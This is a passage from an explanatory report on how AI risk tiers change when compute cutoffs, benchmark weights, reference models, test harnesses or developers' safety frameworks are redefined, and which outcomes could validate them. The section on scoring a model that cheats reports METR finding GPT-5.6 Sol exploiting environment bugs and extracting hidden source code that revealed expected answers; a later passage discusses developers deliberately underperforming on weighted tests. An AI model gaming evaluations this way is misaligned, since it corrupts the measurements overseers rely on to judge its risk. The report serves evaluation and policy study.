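The relative cutoff gives the regulator a nearly constant amount of new work, but much of that stability comes from Kumar and Manning's assumption that developers would keep dividing compute among models in the same way relative to the largest one. In the historical data, the number of models within a factor of 10 of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The 90 percent intervals for the coming years are also wide, from 6 or 7 models to 35.

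A relative cutoff fits the EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities better than a fixed cutoff does, because that definition also compares models with the most advanced ones. But a relative cutoff would be a poor choice if a model's danger depends on what it can do, regardless of what other models can do. A model would then leave the tier when somebody trained a bigger one, even though the first model was no safer than before.

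The rule also depends on a reliable estimate of the largest model's training compute. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A tenth of that is 5 × 10^25, so a relative cutoff based on public information would be lower than the one Erben and colleagues propose. Epoch also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so either growth has paused or developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to estimate it. The Commission could use the figures that developers report to it in confidence, but outsiders couldn't then check the legal cutoff.

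Erben and colleagues raise two further problems. Developers planning a model could not be sure which side of the cutoff it would end up on. The leading companies could also influence the cutoff by choosing when to disclose their largest runs. Suppose one company announced a model trained with 10^28 FLOP. The cutoff would jump from 5 × 10^25 to 10^27, and a competitor's model at 5 × 10^26 would escape the extra duties. The researchers tentatively prefer to have a permanent expert body keep the cutoff under review. They think the body could react faster to a technical breakthrough than a fixed schedule would allow, though developers would find the cutoff harder to predict.

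### Which models would leave the tier?

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP. The newest is from mid-2025, so the list shows the tier shortly before the EU's duties began. Another 22 models are probably below the cutoff, but Epoch could not rule out that they are above it. The following reclassification table applies both cutoffs to these 55 models.

| Estimated compute | Under the 10^25 cutoff | Under the 10^26 cutoff | Models | Examples |
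|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 | In the tier | In the tier | 2 | Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26), Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | In the tier | Out | 23 | GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10^25), GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25), Mistral Large 2 (2.1 × 10^25) |
| Probably above 10^25, no figure | In the tier | Unknown | 8 | o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 3 |
| Probably below 10^25 | Probably out | Almost certainly out | 22 | Kling, Seedance |

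Grok 4 isn't on the list, but it would stay in the tier under either cutoff. The table also leaves out the Commission's power to exempt models above the cutoff and add models below it.

At least 23 of the 33 models would leave the upper tier. The average estimated compute in that tier would rise from about 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the average below the cutoff would rise too, which is the Will Rogers effect. Eight of the 12 developers on the list would have no models left in the tier: Meta, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu and Aramco. The eight models without a compute figure all come from OpenAI and Google, so whether those two companies stay depends on compute figures they haven't published.

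This table lacks the number of events in each cell, which was the most useful part of the cholesterol table, but the break-even calculation still works with an assumed number. Suppose one of the 23 departing models would cause a serious incident that the duties would have prevented, and the other 22 would not. Raising the cutoff would then be worthwhile only if that incident is less than 22 times as bad as imposing the duties needlessly on one model. A catastrophe is plainly worse than that. If none of the 23 would cause such an incident, raising the cutoff is an improvement however the two harms are weighed. The decision therefore depends on how many of the 23 would cause one, which nobody knows, although the Commission's power to add individual models would reduce the harm from a mistake if used in time.

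Epoch's list has no capability scores that could substitute for the missing events, and adding scores would make the test circular. For seven of the 25 models with a compute figure, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, Epoch inferred the compute from benchmark scores. Those models would appear to confirm that compute tracks capability because Epoch had assumed it, so a fair test would have to leave them out. Epoch considers only nine of its estimates high-precision, and of those nine models only Grok-3 is above 10^26 FLOP, which is too few to show whether a tier is valid.

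### How a wrong estimate could misplace a model

Epoch tested its benchmark method on models with known compute by leaving out a model or family and predicting its compute from the others. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5. Epoch published seven of these comparisons, and in two the estimate fell on the wrong side of 10^25 FLOP. For example, Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25.

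An error of that size could change the table. If GPT-4.5 used 2.2 times its estimated compute, it used 1.4 × 10^26 and would stay in the tier after the change. Epoch's estimate for Claude Opus 4 is a guess based on the likely size of Anthropic's other models. Its range is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so Claude Opus 4, one of the two models in the top row, may not belong there. The range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, which covers nearly the whole gap between the cutoffs.

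Developers know their own compute much better than Epoch does, and the law relies on their figures, but small errors still matter when many models are close to a cutoff. Six of the 25 estimates are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so an overestimate of 30 percent, the largest error the Commission's guidelines allow, could have put any of them in the tier by mistake. No estimate was that close to 10^26. The nearest were GPT-4.5, about a third below, and Claude Opus 4, 50 percent above. A higher cutoff would have produced fewer doubtful cases in mid-2025, but that advantage will shrink as more developers reach that scale.

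### Changing the tier without moving the cutoff

The Commission could also change which models fall in the tier by changing what counts as training compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains ten models, each with 10^25 FLOP, and combines them into a mixture-of-experts model. The combined model's training compute is 10^26 FLOP if all ten figures are added together, but 10^25 if only the largest is counted. This tenfold difference is as large as the proposed change to the cutoff.

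They recommend different rules for different ways of combining models. If each of the ten used slightly more than 10^25 FLOP and none shared any training, their rules would give these results:

| How the developer combines the models | Rule | Compute counted | Under a 10^26 cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them separate and sends each question to a suitable one | No adding | Just over 10^25 each | Out |
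| Builds them into one mixture-of-experts model | Maximum | Just over 10^25 | Out |
| Merges their parameters into a single set | Sum | Just over 10^26 | In |

All three versions are in the tier under the current cutoff, so the choice of rule affects their classification only if the cutoff rises. With ten smaller models of 5 × 10^24 FLOP each, the choice would already matter, because a merged model would count as 5 × 10^25 FLOP and be in the tier, while a mixture-of-experts model would count as 5 × 10^24 FLOP and be outside it.

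The researchers use the maximum because combining existing models mostly reuses abilities those models already have. But they say merging adds little ability for the compute involved, so the same reasoning would seem to favor the maximum for merging too. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute under the maximum rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They had seen no evidence that this was becoming common or saved any compute, and would reconsider the rule if it did.

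Erben and colleagues would count the training that merged models share only once. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, makes ten specialized versions with another 2 × 10^23 FLOP each, and merges them. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the current cutoff, although each version alone is below it. Counting the base model's training ten times would give 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

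Synthetic data can have a similar effect. The Commission counts the compute used to generate the data when they are private. The researchers would generally leave it out, because a developer can reuse the data to train other models. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private data, the model would be above a 10^26 cutoff under the Commission's approach and below it under the researchers'.

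Even the choice of formula could change a model's tier. Erben and colleagues found that estimates from hardware records and from parameter counts differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A model estimated at 0.85 × 10^26 from hardware records and 1.2 × 10^26 from parameter counts would have a mean of 1.01 × 10^26. The hardware estimate would put it below the proposed cutoff, the parameter estimate would put it above, and the mean would put it just above.

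### Who wants the cutoff to change?

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher cutoff to reduce the burden on their own companies. On Epoch's list, the only European developer that would benefit is Mistral, a French company whose two listed models used an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Most of the other models that would fall below the new cutoff belong to American and Chinese companies. The list doesn't include models that European companies were still planning, so it may understate what the two governments hoped to gain.

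Bertuzzi also reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and prominent advocate of AI safety, supported revising the cutoff and adding a way for developers to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Act already lets a developer argue that its model is not among the most advanced, so these experts presumably wanted a clearer or broader right. They didn't necessarily support 10^26, since someone worried about efficient but dangerous models could want to revise the cutoff for the opposite reason from France and Germany.

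In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states on an update at a September meeting. It preferred to make the update through a delegated act, separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. The Omnibus, the law that later came out of that effort, left the duties for systemic-risk models on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review.

The Commission has moved slowly since. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the compute cutoff among the Commission's priorities for the year. The note gave lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk, which could have helped the Commission identify dangerous models that a higher cutoff would miss. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported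 that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. No later decision is known.

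## What happens when capability tests or their cutoffs change?

The Commission could sort models by their scores on capability tests instead of moving its compute cutoff. Scores are closer than compute to the EU AI Act's definition of the systemic-risk tier, which depends on what a model can do. But a score also depends on which tests an assessor chooses and how the assessor runs them and combines the results. A change in any of these can move a model to another tier even if the model hasn't changed.

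### A capability cutoff for the EU

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, designed a capability cutoff for the Joint Research Centre.

They begin by choosing benchmarks, standard sets of test problems. A benchmark should be widely accepted, publicly available and cheap to run, and it should measure general abilities or a skill that the other benchmarks leave out. It should not be used if it is saturated, which means the three best models score within one percentage point of the highest possible score. The researchers propose six benchmarks and, as a demonstration, ran four of them on 33 models: MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning), GPQA-diamond (questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

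The next step is to combine the scores. The researchers rescale each benchmark so that the scores have an average of zero and the same spread, then apply principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the sum works as a rough measure of general ability. In the demonstration, the benchmarks received these weights:

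| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 |

To find a model's total, the regulator writes each score as a fraction, multiplies it by its weight, adds the four results and subtracts 5.25.

The weights look uneven mainly because scores vary more on some benchmarks than on others. After rescaling, each benchmark contributes about a quarter of the total. This total captures 69 percent of the variation in the scores. The rest consists of differences between models' strengths that a single number can't show.

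The cutoff is the total of a reference model, which the regulator picks because it is just advanced enough to belong in the tier. The demonstration used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 73.5, 43.9, 47.6 and 90.2 percent on the four benchmarks:

2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 = 0.98

With unrounded weights, the total is 0.99, and nine of the 33 models reach it, including GPT-4o itself. Every six months, the regulator would replace saturated benchmarks, update the test instructions and adjust the cutoff to match the most advanced models. Models that fell below the new cutoff would leave the tier.

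This cutoff puts some models in a different tier than the compute cutoff does. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about four times the EU's cutoff of 10^25 FLOP, but the model has a total of only 0.52. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU cutoff, but has a total of 1.11. Switching from compute to capability would move Llama out of the tier and Qwen into it. That doesn't show which cutoff better predicts harm, and Hobbhahn and colleagues claim only to identify high-impact capabilities.

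To save money, the researchers would not run every benchmark on every model. A model that scored below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would stay out of the tier without further tests. A second check would use GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with illustrative minimum scores of 40 and 45 percent. These shortcuts can exclude a model that the formula would include. Suppose a model scores 64 percent on MMLU-Pro and would score 60, 80 and 95 percent on the other three benchmarks. Its total would be 2.10, far above the cutoff, but the researchers would never run those three tests.

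The demonstration also shows that test procedures can affect a model's ranking. DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out this failure and say that a real system would have to be much more rigorous.

### How an unchanged model can change tier

Suppose a regulator uses two tests, one of knowledge and one of programming. Model X scores 80 on knowledge and 50 on programming. The reference model, A, scores 70 and 65. The regulator later gives knowledge more weight, then replaces A with a stronger reference model, B, which scores 75 and 70.

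| Weights (knowledge, programming) | Reference model | Reference total | Model X's total | Model X's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | A | 67.5 | 65 | Lower |
| 70%, 30% | A | 68.5 | 71 | Upper |
| 70%, 30% | B | 73.5 | 71 | Lower |

Model X enters the tier and then leaves it, though its abilities don't change. The new weights also raise A's total, so a regulator who changes the weights has to recalculate the cutoff too.

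In the published scores, for example, the November 2024 version of Mistral Large has a total of 0.94, just below GPT-4o. The regulator might drop the HumanEval benchmark first, because Hobbhahn and colleagues thought the best models might already have saturated it. Mistral Large would then enter the tier, because it averages 55.7 percent on the other three benchmarks and GPT-4o averages 55.0. A new reference model would have a larger effect. By July 2025 the researchers considered o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, a more realistic choice than GPT-4o. If the regulator used o1-preview, the early version in their data, only two of the nine models would stay in the tier.

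Hobbhahn and colleagues consider their method robust because the ranking barely changed when they removed one benchmark at a time. Their figures imply that, in the worst case, 23 of the 528 pairs of models swapped places. This suggests that the ranking as a whole is stable, but a cutoff is affected only by swaps between the reference model and another model. One such swap can change a company's duties.

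Totals from different editions are also hard to compare. The rescaling gives the average model in the data a total of zero, so adding stronger models generally lowers the totals of the models already there. A regulator who updated the data but kept the 0.99 cutoff could accidentally remove models from the tier.

These examples assume that the model stays the same, but developers often modify models after release. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing both versions and comparing their abilities, or their answers to individual questions. It leaves regulators to decide how large a difference makes a model new. Anyone comparing tiers before and after a redefinition needs a similar check, to avoid mistaking the effect of a model update for the effect of the new definition.

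### A statistical correction

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a regularly updated list of the results. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

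chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the expert's time and h is the model's time horizon. The chance of success is 50 percent when t equals h. With a larger β, that chance falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted these curves. Its method had included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. The strongest models' success rate falls to half only on tasks near the longest in the set, where METR has little data, and for these models the shallow curves made h too long. METR (2026) reports that the correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent.

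Suppose a regulator had put models with a time horizon of at least 12 hours in an upper tier. After the correction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. Its earlier figure must have been higher, though no more than about 15 hours, so the correction would have moved the model out of the tier.

Other reasonable choices would have changed Opus 4.6's time horizon more. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and on the private tasks alone, the model's time horizon was 7 hours and 11 minutes. Changing the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which was better than its real performance, lowered its time horizon from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and fell to 50 percent success at a shorter task length. If tiers are based on time horizon,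 a model could therefore leave the upper tier by getting better at easy tasks.

METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these modelling decisions. Its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, for example from about 6 to 24 hours for a model estimated at 12 hours. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But it measured how long people took on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. A 12-hour cutoff would therefore fall where the measurements are weakest.

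### Scoring a model that cheats

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

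METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column applies the invented 12-hour cutoff.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Lower |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Upper |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported | Upper |

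METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

The best way to score cheating depends on what the tier should predict. If it should predict whether a model could carry out long research projects, cheating on a task is no evidence that the model can do the work. But if it should predict whether a model could break into computer systems or escape its restrictions, a successful exploit is evidence of that ability, and counting it as a failure discards that evidence. A regulator concerned about both could record the rate of cheating separately.

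METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it concluded that the model had not. That was a reasonable response to a failed measurement, but some of the evidence came from OpenAI itself. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the published evaluation. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

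### One model with two test setups

The software that connects a model to a test can also change the model's tier. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules a model has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with one setup and 99.9 percent with another. With a hypothetical cutoff of 80 percent, the first score would put the model in the lower tier and the second would put it in the upper tier.

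According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the model in the Standard setup carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the software in the Provider Adapter setup preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even with its reasoning setting off. That is 34 points higher than its Standard score with reasoning at the maximum.

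OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a setup change, similar to the one for Astra, that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

News reports of Astra's release often compared its 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW points out that Sol's score came from the Standard setup. When both models are tested with that setup, the difference is 54.9 points instead of 92.1. The other 37.2 points come from testing Astra with different software. Comparing only the first and last figures combines the effects of changing the model and changing the software, much as it would in the cholesterol study, where the equation and the cutoffs changed together.

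A regulator would therefore have to specify the setup as well as the cutoff. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend detailed instructions for every test, but they don't think tests of software agents need the best possible setup, because the aim is to compare models with each other. The comparison is valid if a better setup helps every model about equally. But if the cutoff marks a fixed level of danger, a score from a basic setup could put a dangerous model in the lower tier, because people who misuse the model can choose whatever setup works best.

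### Revisions to developers' frameworks

Developers can also rewrite their own capability tiers. A revision can change the capability that defines a tier, the evidence the developer must collect, or the duties that follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) identified changes of all three kinds.

| Framework | Earlier version | Later version | What changed |
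|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0, AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example twofold, from 2020–2024 rates | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" | Capability |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0, cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition | Capability |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Names specific kinds of help, such as with dual-use scientific protocols | "Uplift in reference scenarios" | Capability |
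| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0, safety cases | The company will update its argument that a model is safe | It may do so if monitoring shows a need | Evidence |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0, deployment | No provision about competitors | The company may justify deployment by how little risk a model adds to competitors' models | Duties |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3 | Commits to pause on its own if safeguards are inadequate | Drops this commitment | Duties |
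| OpenAI beta to version 2 | Describes a program for finding new categories of risk | Omits it | The process for adding tiers |

Stelling and colleagues do not report that any model changed tier because of these revisions. Dropping a duty or a search for new risks would not by itself change a model's tier. Google DeepMind's new capability definitions could, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had. For example, a model might make AI research 1.8 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024. Under the earlier definition, it would fall a little short of the twofold example. Under the later one, the result would depend on which years count as historical. If research had already become 1.5 times as fast before the model appeared, it would be only 1.2 times as fast with the model as in recent years.

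The clearest case of a revision affecting a model comes from another company, xAI. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the cyberattack thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published that August, left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. The draft was not binding, so this is not a full reclassification, but it shows why researchers need to keep old versions of these frameworks.

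Revisions are not always attempts to avoid duties. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may have learned that its first threshold was poor, or may have stronger practices than its framework describes. They credit Anthropic with publishing extensive reasons for dropping its pause commitment, while xAI and Google DeepMind made changes without clear explanations.

Under some thresholds, a model's risk tier can also change when the developer has revised nothing. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor released an equally capable model, Meta's model might no longer meet that condition, even with the same capabilities.

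### Thresholds without numbers

Vague thresholds are common. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100 percent, where 10 percent means the company barely addressed the criterion. Eight of the 12 scored 10 percent or less on quantitative thresholds for dangerous capabilities. No company scored more than 10 percent on setting measurable standards for its deployment safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which attackers get past them.

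OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is one of the exceptions. It describes a model that can produce a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. This would be difficult to measure, but two assessors would at least know what to measure, and the 2024 baseline wouldn't change.

Companies quantify the severity of harm more often than its probability. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI uses a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion for some kinds of misuse. None of the 12 companies combines the severity of harm with a probability, so researchers can't test the calibration of these tiers directly, just as they can't for the legal tiers.

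The assessment's scores depend on the researchers' judgment, and their employer, SaferAI, had helped G42, one of the companies, write its framework. The researchers also scored what companies promised, not how well the promises would work, so a company could do well on this criterion by choosing a precise number that is far too high.

### When a test cannot rule a capability out

When a test doesn't show which side of a cutoff a model is on, a regulator can put the model in the higher tier as a precaution. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a version of this rule for deciding who may use an AI system. Under their version, if a developer has not shown that a system is safe, or if users can remove its safeguards, the regulator should either give the system the narrowest access its tier allows or provisionally place it one tier up until the developer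 supplies evidence.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows the effect of such a rule. METR's usual method gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, just below the hypothetical 12-hour cutoff, but the confidence interval extended to 40 hours. A regulator who relied on the central estimate would leave the model in the lower tier, while one who required evidence that its time horizon was below 12 hours would move it up.

Suppose assessors think a model has a 10 percent chance of having a dangerous capability, and a flawed test gives them no further information. By the formula for the threshold probability, placing the model in the higher tier as a precaution is worthwhile if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. If a better test reduced the chance to 1 percent, a miss would have to be more than 99 times as bad. Precaution therefore gives developers a reason to pay for better tests, since good evidence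 can release them from duties.

Including models with inconclusive tests also makes the tier harder to validate. Suppose the tier contains 10 models that have shown a dangerous capability, and four of them cause incidents, a rate of 40 percent. The regulator then adds 10 models with inconclusive tests, one of which causes an incident. The tier's rate falls to 25 percent, although none of the models has become safer. Researchers should record why each model is in the tier so that they can calculate a separate rate for each group.

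This problem will grow if models improve faster than tests do. As more models approach the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks, assessors will be able to rule out less about them. A precautionary tier could then fill up because the tests are too easy, even if few of the models in it are dangerous.

### Taking the highest tier on any measure

Toh and Jain also have a simple rule for combining several measures. They rate a system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in the field where people use it, and a combination of its purpose and safety record. The system's tier is the highest of the four ratings:

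tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, purpose and safety)

A system rated 2, 3, 1 and 2 goes into tier 3, its highest rating, although its average rating is 2. Training compute, one of the proposed indicators of capability, would only set a minimum tier, so low compute could not cancel out a worrying test result.

The highest-tier rule suits dangers that depend on a single ability. If a model were excellent at cyberattacks but ordinary at everything else, a weighted total, like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, could put it in the lower tier because its other scores would lower the total. The highest-tier rule also makes it harder for developers to cheat. A developer could keep a weighted total below the cutoff by making its model do badly on one heavily weighted test, but under the highest-tier rule it would have to do this on every measure that pointed to the upper tier.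 Hobbhahn and colleagues think damage to a developer's reputation would discourage such cheating, and they would let the regulator's own result override the developer's if the regulator's were much better.

The disadvantage is that false alarms add up. Suppose each of four measures wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless systems, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one flags a given harmless system is

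1 − 0.9^4 = 34 percent

A fifth measure would raise it to 41 percent. Real measures overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but adding one can only move systems to a higher tier. Adding measures also improves detection. By the same arithmetic, four measures that each catch half of the dangerous systems would together catch 94 percent. Toh and Jain don't test their rule on real systems, so the size of this tradeoff in practice is unknown.

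The rule also affects whether correcting a measurement changes a model's tier. METR's correction to Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon would have moved the model down from the upper tier if that were the only measure putting it there, but not if another measure did too. To tell these cases apart, regulators need to record the tier that each measure gives, not just the highest one.

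## Which outcomes can AI tiers be tested against?

A regulator can't validate a tier by measuring compute or capability alone; it also needs an outcome to compare the tier with. Doctors and prison officials could test their risk tiers against counts of deaths, heart attacks and arrests. The four main candidates for AI are reported incidents, controlled trials of whether AI helps people do harmful tasks, simulated attacks, and expert judgement. The outcomes closest to harm have the fewest usable observations.

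| Outcome | How close it is to harm | Observations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | Actual harm, or a near miss | No public dataset appears to link incidents to models' tiers |
| Controlled trials | Whether people with AI can do part of a harmful task | 153 people in the largest public laboratory trial, of whom nine finished |
| Simulated attacks | Whether a model can do a harmful task in an artificial setting | Nine models in one exercise by April 2026, three in a harder one that December |
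| Expert judgement | What informed people think would happen | Easy to collect, but rarely compared with results |

### Reported incidents

To test a tier against incidents, researchers need to know which model was involved in each incident and its tier at the time. News reports may omit this. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, an AI-powered hack in 2026 left some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions down for days. The article doesn't name the model used, so a researcher couldn't count the hack for or against any tier.

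Even when the model is known, it can be in several tiers at once. It might be above the EU's compute cutoff, below California's, and at the "High" level of its developer's own framework. Researchers should record all of these tiers as of the day of the incident, so that a later redefinition doesn't move old incidents from one tier to another.

The laws that require incident reports will also produce lopsided records, because the reporting duty applies only to developers of models in the EU's systemic-risk tier or above California's compute cutoff. Even if models below these cutoffs caused just as many incidents, most official reports would concern models above them.

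Incidents serious enough to meet California's definition of catastrophic risk will be too rare to test tiers against for a long time. Smaller incidents are more common, but a cutoff that predicts minor fraud may not predict catastrophes.

### The laboratory trial

Researchers running a controlled trial observe every participant, so they don't depend on anyone to report what happened. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the laboratory work of producing a virus. The main outcome was whether participants finished the three core tasks, and the staff who assessed the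 results didn't know who had used AI.

Four people with AI finished (5.2 percent), compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its result is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

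Other results from the trial slightly favored AI. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

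The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made a stronger claim in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, announcing that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. The announcement contains no figures for this claim, so it is hard to weigh against the trial.

The trial compared people who had AI with people who didn't, whereas a test of a tier would compare people using models above the cutoff with people using models below it. Participants could choose among leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that both were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A third group, limited to models trained with less than that, would have made the trial a test of the EU cutoff.

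Such a trial would have to be much larger. Suppose 5 percent of people succeed with lower-tier models and 10 percent with upper-tier ones. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430 people

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detecting a difference. Each group would need more than five times as many people as Hong and colleagues had.

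### Simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and records whether models can take control of them. One exercise has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished in six of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had earlier reported two successes in 10 for GPT-5.5, so one more success raised its rate from 20 to 30 percent.

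In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder exercise, in which the designers had not deliberately planted a way in. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. OpenAI puts both Astra models in its "Critical" tier for cybersecurity, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Sol came out before OpenAI had placed any model in that tier.

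The results match the tiers perfectly, but they come from three models made by one company. The 23 successes came from repeated tests of only two models, so they are good evidence that those two can reliably complete the exercise but almost no evidence about the next model that OpenAI calls Critical.

The exercise also isn't independent of the tier. OpenAI defines its Critical tier by a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a simulated attack is one way to measure that ability. A tier will nearly always look valid if researchers check it with a test similar to the one that set it.

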